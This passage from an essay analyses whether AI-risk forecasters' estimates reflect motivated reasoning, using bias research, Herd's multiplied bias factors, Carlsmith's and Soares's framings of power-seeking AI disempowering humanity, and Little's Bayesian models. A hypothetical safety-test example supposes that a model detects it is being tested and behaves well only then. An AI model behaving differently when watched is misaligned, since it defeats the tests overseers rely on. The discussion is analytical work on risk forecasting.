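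Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that having to answer to others makes people more self-critical only under special conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that people who must answer for something they cannot take back become more extreme and more rigid.

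A well-known pessimist meets almost none of those conditions. He formed his opinion long ago, he knows what his followers think, and he may believe critics at AI companies have no right to lecture him. Beck quotes a warning from Lerner and Tetlock's review that people who feel pressed by an illegitimate audience may assert their views "even more vigorously". If so, an essay by the founders of Mechanize might lower w. But these effects are not very dependable. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that accountability had no significant effect on the bias it examined, and cites earlier pooled analyses in which the effects depended heavily on the circumstances.

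Moderates also state their estimates in public, so they too have something to defend, but they can revise them more easily. If Bengio went from 20% to 35%, few people would call it a retraction. A pessimist who went from 93% to 70% would have to explain what had been wrong with his book. With the risks of 5% and 95% from the earlier example, he would be raising w from 2% to about 28%.

### Livelihood and loyalty

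Barnett and colleagues' essay started a long argument about money when someone reposted it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and donations. One reader found it hard to trust authors whose business was accelerating AI. Another replied that the same reasoning applied to pessimists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was paying Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. The reader argued that donations would probably stop if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, and doubted that their skills were worth much elsewhere. The reader later explained that the aim was to show how easily anyone can make such an accusation, not to accuse the two of anything.

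Several people thought the financial incentives actually worked against pessimism. One noted that a safety researcher at OpenAI could start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably return to that work. Another participant claimed that an endorsement from Soares and Yudkowsky would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, because it would draw in talented people who now avoid the industry. A sceptic was willing to bet $10,000 that Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for one. Others questioned whether Yudkowsky could get even a junior job building modern AI systems, and pointed out that $600,000 would be an enormous salary in almost any other research field.

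When a reader suggested that a donor had funded Yudkowsky's salary so that he could change his mind without going broke, Yudkowsky replied that the gift was a single cryptocurrency donation that had not come through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely, or to change his mind if he needed to. One of the Mechanize essay's authors said the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky was very weak. He thought people's views depend far more on their friends and social circle than on their pay.

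The exchange settled little about what Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere, but that may not matter much. A financial motive would explain a w near zero only if MIRI's donors rewarded near-certainty of doom more than serious alarm, which is far from obvious. One participant suggested that a softer, more mainstream position might bring in more donations. An institute that put p(doom) at 50% would still have an excellent reason to ask for money. Its funding might therefore discourage its leaders from saying 1%, but it gives them little reason to prefer 99% to 50%.

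Loyalty could do more, because a group can punish even small changes of view. If its members think most people can't face how bad the situation is, someone who becomes more hopeful may look as if he can't face it either. He can avoid that by finding the hopeful argument unconvincing. A commenter who was worried about AI and had researched cognitive biases for years listed loyalty to the group and the wish to be proved right among the emotional reasons that people in the field have to believe in doom. Another reader observed that some circles treat Yudkowsky rather like a prophet, a reward that no AI company could offer him. These comments are only testimony, since nobody in the exchange had measured whether pessimists who have more pessimist friends give hopeful arguments less credit. Friends also tend to agree for many reasons besides loyalty.

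### A taste for the end of the world

A taste for drama would affect which outcomes a pessimist imagines in detail. The worldview in which regulators and engineers patch AI systems year after year, with a few nasty accidents, makes a dull story. Someone who finds it dull may never work out how it would go, and then give it little weight because he can't picture it. He can easily picture extinction, which he has thought about every day for years.

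Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed Americans and Canadians for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), with 2,079 people in six pilot studies and 1,409 in a preregistered main study. About a third of Americans thought the world would end in their lifetimes. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that these people tended to see global risks, including AI, as more severe, to fear them more, and to be more willing to accept costly action to stop them.

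This fits the charge against pessimists only loosely. Billet and colleagues studied people from a range of religious backgrounds, including evangelical Protestants, Catholics, Muslims and people with no religion, but did not examine professional AI forecasters separately. The link could also run either way. Expecting the end may lead someone to exaggerate the danger from AI, or fear of AI may lead them to say that the end is near. And if a third of the country has the relevant inclination, it cannot by itself explain why a small number of technical people reached estimates of 95% or more. Billet did not take his findings as a reason to dismiss anyone. He said in UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that such narratives matter "whether or not any particular apocalyptic narrative is accurate".

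The pessimists' apocalypse also seems to lack some of the usual appeal. According to Religion News Service, some religious believers find talk of the end reassuring because they see it as a sign of God's power and believe they are on God's side. Billet told DW that people can better tolerate distressing threats if they believe that they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares may feel that they have a part to play, but they expect nothing afterwards. PsyPost describes experiments led by Uri Lifshin, who expected people without a belief in the soul to find a scientific prediction of the end more threatening. Such people, including secular pessimists, can hope to live on only through their work and other people's memories, and extinction would end both.

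People's behaviour may show whether they believe a prediction or only enjoy it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which 8% of respondents worldwide expected the apocalypse that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, although they would never have had to repay them if the world had ended. *Dreaming of the end of the world* suggests that some people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown similarly, but finds no sign of this in the climate scientists who predict catastrophe. Leading AI pessimists also look more like believers, since they have spent years campaigning and have reorganised their careers around the danger. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't answer the charge of motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners also believe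 their conclusions.

### Failed prophecies

Critics often place AI pessimists in a long line of people who wrongly predicted the end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker suddenly began to worry that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* applies the comparison to Yudkowsky himself, noting that in the early 2000s he expected his own team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

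A long record of failed predictions is a fair reason to start from a low probability. It is weaker evidence than it looks when the prediction is extinction, because nobody would be left to record a success. The early forecast also fits the comparison badly. It was a mistake about dates, and Yudkowsky made it when he still hoped to build the thing himself. (How well pessimists have forecast AI since then is a separate matter.)

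The comparison with prophecy owes much of its force to *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They and their assistants infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. According to the book, when the flood did not come, the most committed members believed more strongly than before and began to look for converts. If people normally respond this way, no failed forecast will lead a pessimist to raise w.

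In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a critique, based on Festinger's archived papers, that contradicted most of the famous story. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts before the flood was due, and that many members gave up their beliefs soon after it failed to arrive. He also found that the researchers had interfered, and that one had posed as a spiritual authority to members. Festinger's book is therefore poor evidence that disappointed believers usually become more committed. The accountability experiments do not depend on it, and they support the more modest claim that people who must defend a position think about it one-sidedly.

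Martin's followers also had a date, 22 December 1954, on which they could discover their mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, but they don't name a year. The lack of a date helps them avoid embarrassment but also deprives them of an obvious occasion to reconsider.

### Yudkowsky's reversals

The pessimists' best answer to the charge of stubbornness is Yudkowsky's history. Samuel recounts that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence. In the forum discussion, Yudkowsky said he realised in 2001 that making such a system safe might need separate work. He told his institute's main backer, who had been supporting it on the premise that it would go straight to building superintelligence. In the early 2020s he changed course again, saying that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time and that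 MIRI would mostly turn to warning the world. He pointed out that he had not lost his job over either change.

These reversals count against the idea that he cannot admit a mistake in public. The first also shows that his original worry did not come from a pessimist's reputation or pessimist friends, since he had neither yet. But both changes were towards greater alarm. The charge is that commitment now stops him from raising w, and he has not yet given an example of doing so. The second reversal made him despair more about the solution but barely changed his view of the danger.

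Pessimists also reply that they would love to be wrong. Yudkowsky told Samuel that superintelligence is humanity's only bet for settling other galaxies one day. The commenter who had studied biases described a strong temptation to overrate the arguments that AI is safe, in order to say "let's build it" and perhaps save loved ones from disease and death. This person thought that, on balance, motivated reasoning about AI pushes people more towards optimism. In response to the charge of drama, Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist".

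This reply deserves considerable weight. A pessimist gives up the future he most wanted and has to live with the thought that his family will die. If he holds the belief anyway, something must outweigh the pain. That may be evidence, as he says, but it could also be the satisfaction of seeing what others cannot, or the company of people who agree. These rewards could make the belief hard to give up even if it hurts on most days.

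### Why alarmed people write more

Even if no pessimist were biased, readers could still end up with too low a w, because people who think everyone is about to die have a powerful reason to write about it. A sceptic of AI risk made this argument by analogy with religion. Suppose two polite missionaries with well-prepared arguments visit a man who has never thought about God. He waits for atheists to knock on his door too, but none come, and when he looks for them online he finds mostly crude jokes. He concludes that the missionaries are probably right, though he has only learned that believers have more reason to knock on doors.

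Someone new to AI risk can make the same mistake. She finds polished videos, articles by full-time researchers and a friendly local group, and then looks for the other side. Most people who find the danger implausible have read an article or two and returned to their own work. The sceptic estimated that AI safety had attracted roughly half a billion dollars, while almost no organisation existed to argue that the danger was exaggerated. The people who did argue it were often angry, partisan or mainly interested in making jokes, which weakened their criticism. The sceptic admitted to writing partly out of annoyance and partly for fun, and had earned nothing from it.

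The gap distorts the reader's evidence, but it is not itself evidence of which side is right. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer also cared more than the people who ignored them, and they were correct. But a reader who sets w by comparing the quality of what each side has published will set it too low, even if she has no motive of her own and no one is dishonest. She would do better to ask how good the case for a benign worldview would be if equally able people had spent as many years on it.

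Money can close the gap, as it did in the climate debate, where fossil fuel companies with billions of dollars at stake paid for a well-organised case against the science. The sceptic expected AI companies to start funding critics of AI risk once regulation threatened their profits. Barnett and colleagues opened their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. That accusation gave them a reason to write a careful reply, which most unworried people lack, but their first reader distrusted the reply for the same reason.

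## How small biases add up to a large change in weight

Psychologists usually find a modest effect when they measure bias in a single task. An effect of that size would be unlikely to move anyone's weight on the benign worldview, w, from 40% to 2%. Seth Herd argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that single-task results understate the problem, because someone who thinks about AI risk for years makes biased judgements at several stages. He argues that these biases multiply because each stage supplies the material for the next.

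Herd describes four stages at which bias can enter. A person first chooses a framing, the set of questions and possibilities within which he considers the evidence. He then selects which evidence to look at, evaluates how good it is, and later remembers some of it better than the rest. The four stages repeat through the people he trusts, who have their own biases. Herd gives each of these eight stages a Bayes factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, and a factor of 1.12 tilts the odds by 12% towards the view the person already holds or would like to hold.

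| Stage | Very careful debiaser | Careful about evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Framing, through others | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Selecting, through others | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluating, through others | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
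| Remembering, through others | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| After adjusting for correlation | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| A fair 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

(Herd cuts off decimals instead of rounding, so the last three percentages are really closer to 70%, 87% and 98%.)

The person who is careful about evidence is Herd's caricature of an average scientist, who reads all sides but is attached to his own framing. The typical thinker is the average volunteer in a psychology experiment. Herd hopes to become a very careful debiaser but does not claim to be one.

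The scientist and the typical thinker differ only in how they select evidence, and this alone triples the total. AI experts are hard to place in the table because most of them have already heard the main arguments on both sides. Herd suggests that experts select evidence mostly by choosing which arguments to take seriously and think through, and he is unsure how large the bias is in that case. To place Yudkowsky or Bengio, a critic would have to know which objections each had spent time on.

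### The adjustment and the doubling

Some biases push against each other. A researcher who has long expected doom may also want to be wrong, for example. Herd allows for this with a guessed correlation of 0.7, and says that he multiplies the total by it. But 1.55 × 0.7 is 1.09, and his table has 1.39. His figures actually fit a different formula:

adjusted factor = 1 + 0.7 × (total factor − 1)

This leaves an unbiased person unbiased, whereas multiplying by 0.7 would turn a factor of 1 into 0.7. But Herd gives no derivation for it, and it fits poorly with a model in which factors multiply. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, so shrinking the logarithms is more natural. Suppose 85% of the total push, measured in logarithms, goes towards the favoured view and 15% goes against it. The net push is then 70% of the total, so the total factor is raised to the power of 0.7.

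That gives factors of 1.36, 2.09, 4.66 and 18.3, which turn a fair 50% into 58%, 68%, 82% and 95%. The change hardly matters for careful people but cuts the factor by more than half for the person in the echo chamber.

The social stages matter even more. Herd reasons that people we respect give us a second set of motives and starting beliefs, so he makes their effect about as large as a person's own bias. He found little good evidence on most of these stages and calls the size of the effect a guess. His method may count some biases twice, since choosing what to read by choosing authors one likes is a single biased choice. Without the social stages, and before any adjustment for correlation, the typical thinker's factor falls from 9.01 to 2.93, and the echo chamber's from 63.5 to 6.3.

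Herd also leaves out a social effect that could make the totals larger. If Ann takes her estimate from Bob, and Carol then treats Ann and Bob as two independent experts, Carol counts Bob's opinion twice. In a community where everyone defers a little to everyone else, people can become very confident based on a few original judgements. Herd suspects that for non-experts this effect may exceed all the others combined, but he did not feel able to quantify it.

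### What the studies measured

The figure of 1.9 for selecting evidence has the best support. Herd takes it from a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, who pooled 300 results from experiments in which people chose, usually from a short list, between information that agreed with them and information that did not. The odds of choosing information that agreed with them were 1.92 to 1, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Frimer (2017) gives Hart and colleagues' figure for political issues as 0.46, or about 2.3 to 1 by the same conversion.

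The preference for agreeable information varied a good deal around the average. Hart and colleagues found that it was stronger on questions tied to people's values, which probably include the future of humanity. But it was weaker in people who were confident in their views than in people who were unsure, which counts against assuming that the most certain pessimists are the most selective readers. The preference also reversed when the opposing information was more useful for the task, as it is for someone preparing for a debate. Prominent people on both sides of the AI dispute often have to answer critics, so they have a practical reason to read them.

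A ratio of choices is not a Bayes factor, though, because the effect of reading two articles for every one on the other side depends on how many someone reads and how persuasive they are. Suppose someone reads eight articles for his side and four against. If each article multiplies the odds for the side it supports by 1.1, the four extra ones shift the odds toward his side by a factor of 1.46. If each multiplies the odds by 1.5, the shift is about 5. Herd's 1.9 is a reasonable placeholder, but Hart and colleagues did not measure how far anyone's beliefs moved.

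Reading the other side may not help much if the reader is mainly looking for mistakes. Taber and Lodge tested this in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), using arguments about gun control and affirmative action in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. Students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the organisation that supplied it. The experimenters asked them to be even-handed and said they would have to explain the issue to others. Even so, the most knowledgeable students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

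The students then rated four arguments for a policy and four against. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge generally rated their own side's arguments higher, and spent 25–50% longer on opposing arguments. In the second experiment Taber and Lodge asked the students to list their thoughts, and nearly everything they wrote about opposing arguments was criticism. Students with weak views or little knowledge mostly showed much less bias. According to Herd, later research has not confirmed that expertise makes people more biased, but expertise doesn't usually make them less biased either.

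Herd bases only his highest figure for evaluation, 1.4, on Taber and Lodge's results. His usual figure, 1.12, comes from a meta-analysis of political bias, from which he estimates that people typically rate evidence 8–16% higher when it supports their views. His 10% figure for memory is less certain, because some of the studies he reviewed found no effect or the opposite one. His figures for framing are guesses, as are those for the very careful debiaser, which he sets at about a third of the usual effect. None of the studies behind the table concerned AI risk, and some critics doubt that such studies measure motive at all.

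No study has measured the total effect across all the stages. The closest evidence may be another of Taber and Lodge's results. In a session of less than an hour, students rated the same balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, and the views of the most knowledgeable third became on average 27% more extreme. If every further session added as much, years of reading could produce a very large bias, but the effect might level off quickly once people had rehearsed their favourite rebuttals.

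### Carlsmith's and Soares's framings

Framing can change an estimate before a person has weighed any evidence. Herd found no study he could use to measure this, so he illustrates it with Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

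1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
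5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give his original 5%. His model is conjunctive, meaning that every step must happen for disaster to follow.

Soares's model, which led him to an estimate above 90%, is disjunctive, meaning any one of several failures is enough for disaster. He named three broad things that must all go right. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI to make things good, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI must function well enough to use the solution.

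Suppose someone knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to every question. Carlsmith's six steps then give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, while Soares's three conditions give 87.5% if he treats them as independent. He is equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference comes from which outcome each argument treats as the default.

Even informed people, who don't answer 50% to everything, may be reluctant to give extreme answers. Someone who won't go above 90% for any step will get at most 53% when multiplying six steps and 35% when multiplying ten. Carlsmith worried about this. He tried a version with three premises and others that asked about safety instead of disaster, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent across the versions.

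A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, later answered Carlsmith's six questions. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but their overall probability that all six premises were true was 1%. Part of that fivefold gap may be statistical, since a product of medians need not match any individual's estimate. The rest may come from breaking the question into steps.

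Soares expected the opposite objection, that he had made survival look unlikely by listing so many requirements. He agreed that the requirements were correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others. But he argued that humanity is not very competent, citing the US government's response to COVID-19. His estimate therefore depends less on the length of his list than on his judgement of humanity's competence, which people can dispute while keeping his framing.

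Soares has also answered Carlsmith's questions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called the number "much too low". On three premises nearly identical to those in Carlsmith's short version, the two men gave these probabilities:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
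| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

Going from 5% to 90% multiplies the odds of doom by 171. The two men's answers to these three questions account for a factor of about 60, which leaves a factor of slightly less than 3 for the change from Carlsmith's structure to Soares's. The comparison is rough, because Soares's 90% was a minimum and covered "our lifetimes", while Carlsmith's 5% covered the years to 2070. Most of their disagreement seems to come from what they believe about alignment and its failures rather than from how they arrange the steps.

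The framing may still have influenced those beliefs. Someone who sees survival as a narrow path will find 95% a natural answer to a question about failure. Herd says he can reconcile both framings with his own overall estimate, but only with effort, and that simply accepting either one would move his estimate a long way towards its end of the range. He thinks experts can largely avoid the problem by switching framings often, though it is hard to tell from their published work how often they do.

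### What bias could do to the weight

Suppose a fair reading of the evidence supports a w of 50%, and two people read it with biases in opposite directions, each as large as the one Herd gives his average scientist, a factor of 2.30. One ends up with a w of about 70% and the other with about 30%. With the earlier risks of 5% and 95% on the two worldviews, their p(doom) is 32% and 68% respectively, a gap of 36 points between two fairly careful people who disagree about nothing else. With the typical thinker's factor of 6.60, they would get 17% and 83%.

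Near-certainty is much harder to explain this way. Moving w from 50% to 2% takes a bias of 49, and Herd's worst case, 44.7, leaves w at 2.2%. If the adjustment shrinks the logarithms instead, the worst case is only 18.3, which leaves w at about 5% and p(doom) at 90%. A p(doom) of 99% would take a bias of about 94, even for someone who thinks catastrophe is certain on the catastrophic worldview, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% would take about 950. A critic who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced therefore cannot explain these estimates with the biases in any column of Herd's table.

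Pessimists have the same difficulty in explaining moderates. If the fair weight is 50%, a bias of only 5, which a typical thinker could have, would explain Bengio's w of about 83%. But a pessimist believes the fair weight is more like 2%, in which case Bengio would need a bias of about 240, more than five times Herd's worst case. The pessimist has to suppose that Bengio also lacks some evidence or argument, or has made an ordinary mistake.

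Herd observes that the careful thinkers he knows of, on both sides, rarely hold extreme views, because they allow for the chance that their whole model is wrong. This doesn't show that extreme views come from bias, because Herd also says he recognizes these thinkers by their frequent hedging. He would be unlikely to count someone with a firm and extreme view among them, even if that person had reasoned well.

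Ordinary bias can explain much more if the fair weight is far from 50%. If it is 10%, for example, the fair p(doom) is 86%. A typical thinker with a pessimistic bias then ends up with a w of about 1.7%, and one with an optimistic bias ends up with about 42%. These weights are very close to those of the pessimist (2%) and the moderate (40%) in the earlier example, so ordinary bias could produce both without an echo chamber.

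The pessimist and the moderate are equally biased, but their estimates are off by different amounts. The pessimist's p(doom) rises by 7 points, to 93%, while the moderate's falls by 29, to 57%. If the fair weight were 90% instead, the fair p(doom) would be 14%. The same pessimistic bias would then raise it by 29 points, to 43%, and the optimistic bias would lower it by only 7.

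## Why a motivated reasoner can look like an honest one

Nobody can observe a factor like 6.60 directly. An outsider sees the weight w that someone reports and, at best, how far it moves after a piece of news, and an honest person might have reported the same figures. The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). His result applies when researchers know people's motives only through a proxy, such as their political party, and do not know their priors, meaning what they believed before the news. Under those conditions, according to Herd's summary of the proof, every motivated person has an imaginary counterpart who has no motive and differs otherwise only in his priors, yet would report identical beliefs. Little calls this counterpart a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent".

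Critics who allege motivated reasoning in the AI dispute usually infer what someone wants to believe from facts such as a job at Anthropic or a book predicting extinction. They rarely know what that person thought of a particular safety test before anyone ran it.

### How a motive can pass for a prior

Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, described a motivated reasoner as someone who wants to be accurate but also likes believing some things more than others. The best compromise between these wishes is simple. The person takes the honest probability of each possibility, multiplies it by e^v, where v is how much he likes believing it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With two worldviews, this comes to

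reported odds = honest odds × e^v

where the odds are those in favour of the benign worldview, and v is how much more he likes believing in the benign worldview than in the catastrophic one. Someone with no preference has a v of 0, which leaves the odds alone. A v of 0.7 roughly doubles them, and a v of −0.7 roughly halves them.

A Bayes factor also multiplies the odds, so a motive has the same mathematical form as evidence. If someone then learns something with a Bayes factor of K, the result is

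final odds = honest prior odds × e^v × K

Suppose an honest reading would give a man even odds, but his motive divides them by 49, so he reports a w of 2%. A woman with no motive also reports 2%, based on the arguments alone. If both then see evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of the benign worldview, both will move to about 9%, and they will still agree after every later piece of evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, call a motive that affects only the starting belief "nearly impossible to detect by any design". They also think it does less harm in the long run, because enough evidence will bring people with different motives into agreement. This is less reassuring for AI, where people have to act before most of the evidence is in.

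A motive may also affect how someone treats each new piece of evidence. Two people who start with the same view will then move by different amounts, but that doesn't prove a motive, because honest people also do this when they disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a man would report a w of 57% after a good test result and 35% after a bad one. An observer who doesn't know where he started can always find honest opinions that would explain both numbers. For example, he may have started at 46%, the average of the two, and thought both results equally likely.

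### One safety test and four readers

Suppose an AI company reports that its new model accepted shutdown and admitted its mistakes throughout a long test. Everyone agrees that if the test is sound, a clean result has a 90% chance on the benign worldview and a 30% chance on the catastrophic one, which gives a Bayes factor of 3 favoring the benign worldview. If the test is unsound, perhaps because the model can detect that it is being tested, a clean result has a 90% chance on either worldview and so is evidence for neither.

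How much the result should move a reader therefore depends on how much he trusts the test. If he thinks the test is 75% likely to be sound, the chance of a clean result under the catastrophic worldview is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%, and the Bayes factor is 90/45 = 2. If he thinks it is only 15% likely to be sound, that chance rises to 81% and the Bayes factor falls to 1.11.

The moderate and the pessimist from the earlier example, who start with a w of 40% and 2%, both read the report. Either of them might be honest or motivated:

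| Reader | Trust in the test | Honest Bayes factor | Effect of motive on the odds | w before | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest moderate | 75% | 2 | none | 40% | 57% |
| Motivated moderate | 15% | 1.11 | multiplied by 1.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Honest pessimist | 15% | 1.11 | none | 2% | 2.2% |
| Motivated pessimist | 75% | 2 | divided by 1.8 | 2% | 2.2% |

The moderate's w rises by 17 points and the pessimist's by 0.2 points. A pessimist will say the moderate trusted a weak test because he wanted good news, and a moderate will say the pessimist dismissed a decent one. The reported figures fit both accusations, but they also fit two honest people who disagree about the test. Most of the gap would remain even if they agreed about the test, because an honest pessimist who trusted it as much as the honest moderate does would still go only from 2% to 3.9%.

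A critic could ask both readers how far they trust the test, but their answers may not show which one is the motivated reasoner. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little models people who have preferred conclusions only about certain core beliefs. To keep their overall picture coherent, they may also distort beliefs they have no feelings about, such as whether a test is accurate. The motivated pessimist in the table would then sincerely say that he gives the test a 15% chance of being sound.

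Distrust can also be a reasonable response to a surprising result. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that when people meet evidence that contradicts much of what they know, it may be more sensible for them to conclude that the source is unreliable than that they were wrong about nearly everything. Suppose the moderate and the pessimist both initially give the safety test a 50% chance of being sound. By Bayes' rule, the clean result should lower the moderate's trust to about 38% and the pessimist's to about 26%, because the pessimist finds a clean result from a sound test more surprising. Either can end up trusting the test less than the other expected without having a motive to distrust it.

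Psychologists have recognised this problem since at least 1993, according to Little and Nunnari. James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied it to climate change in 2019. Someone may reject new evidence of warming because he wants it to be wrong, or because he wants the truth but distrusts the scientists. They concluded that existing studies could not identify motivated reasoning about the climate, not that it is rare. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, similarly complained that experiments on political beliefs tended to record people's political identities instead of what they already thought about the question. Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, tried to answer other critics, who argued that the studies behind a meta-analysis of partisan bias had measured rational updating.

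A person can follow Bayes' rule and still be badly wrong. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* gives the example of Americans who kept believing that the 2020 presidential election was rigged as courts threw out one lawsuit after another. If their priors were skewed enough, their refusal to change their minds was consistent with Bayes' rule. Herd finds it odd to call a process fully rational if two equally intelligent people can end up disagreeing just because they met different evidence and different friends first. So a pessimist or a moderate who is cleared of motivated reasoning may still have a poor estimate.

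### Experiments that isolate the motive

Researchers can get around the problem by giving people a motive at random, or by asking a question to which their priors make no difference. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan did something close to both in 2002, with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the usual version, people see four cards and a rule, for example that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, and decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. One card they should turn over shows an even number, because a vowel on its back would refute the rule. Herd cites a meta-analysis of 228 experiments in which only about 25% of people chose that card.

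Dawson and colleagues asked volunteers to test rules that mattered to them personally. For example, they falsely told some people that a rule implied they might die early, while other rules supported a negative stereotype about them. By Herd's account, about 50% of the people with a reason to want the rule false correctly looked for disconfirming evidence, against about 15% of the others. The right cards are the same however plausible anyone finds the rule, so a difference in priors cannot excuse choosing the wrong ones, though it might affect how hard people think. A healthy person who hears that he will die young may look for an error partly out of surprise and partly out of fear.

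In this experiment, the motive made people reason better. A pessimist may look for flaws in a reassuring safety test only because he dislikes the result, and still find a real one. A moderate may do the same with an alarming test. To detect the bias, a critic would have to check whether the pessimist or moderate looks as hard for flaws in results he likes.

Michael Thaler designed a question on which priors should cancel out, in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). He first asked people for a guess about a politically charged fact, such as one about discrimination in the labour market, and had them choose it so that they thought the true answer equally likely to be above or below it. Each person then received a message that the answer was above the guess, or that it was below. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and the person had to estimate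 the probability that the source was truthful. If T is that probability before the message arrives, Bayes' rule gives

P(truthful | "above") = T × P(above) / [T × P(above) + (1 − T) × P(below)]

Since the person has said that above and below are equally likely, those two terms cancel and leave T. An honest person's trust in the source should therefore not change, whether he is a Democrat or a Republican and whatever he believed about discrimination. But Little and Nunnari report that Thaler's participants tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

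This avoids the problem in the safety-test example, where distrust of the source might be honest. It does assume that people's stated guesses match what they believe. Someone who privately expected a higher figure than he gave would have good reason to believe the message "above", without wanting it to be true. But this could explain Thaler's result only if participants misstated their guesses in a politically convenient pattern.

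Democrats and Republicans read different news, so when they disagree about a headline, each may be relying on what they already know. To remove that difference, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, gave volunteers a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The volunteers then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

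The analysis measured separately how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements at all. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, the teams did not differ in prior knowledge, but people more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team. Being put on Team Spain gives a person no information about Nobel Prizes, so this is hard to explain without a motive. Herd describes the effects as small, but the volunteers had belonged to their teams for only a few minutes and had nothing to lose. People in the AI dispute have often spent years in their groups, though we can only guess how much more that matters.

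In *Of Preferences and Priors* (2024), Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto had people rate the methods of scientific studies, and compared ratings of the same methods by people who knew the results and people who did not. According to Herd, people rated the methods much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs. Some of this difference could be honest distrust of surprising results, so they also asked people what they had expected to be true. They found that preferences and prior beliefs had separate effects.

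Their design resembles the AI dispute more closely than a quiz about Spain does, because the participants had real opinions about real research. It is also less conclusive, because nobody assigned the preferences at random. If participants' answers measure their priors only roughly, some of the influence of those priors will look like an effect of their preferences. A version for AI could ask researchers to rate the design of a safety test, showing the result to only some of them.

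### When arguing for a position creates the motive

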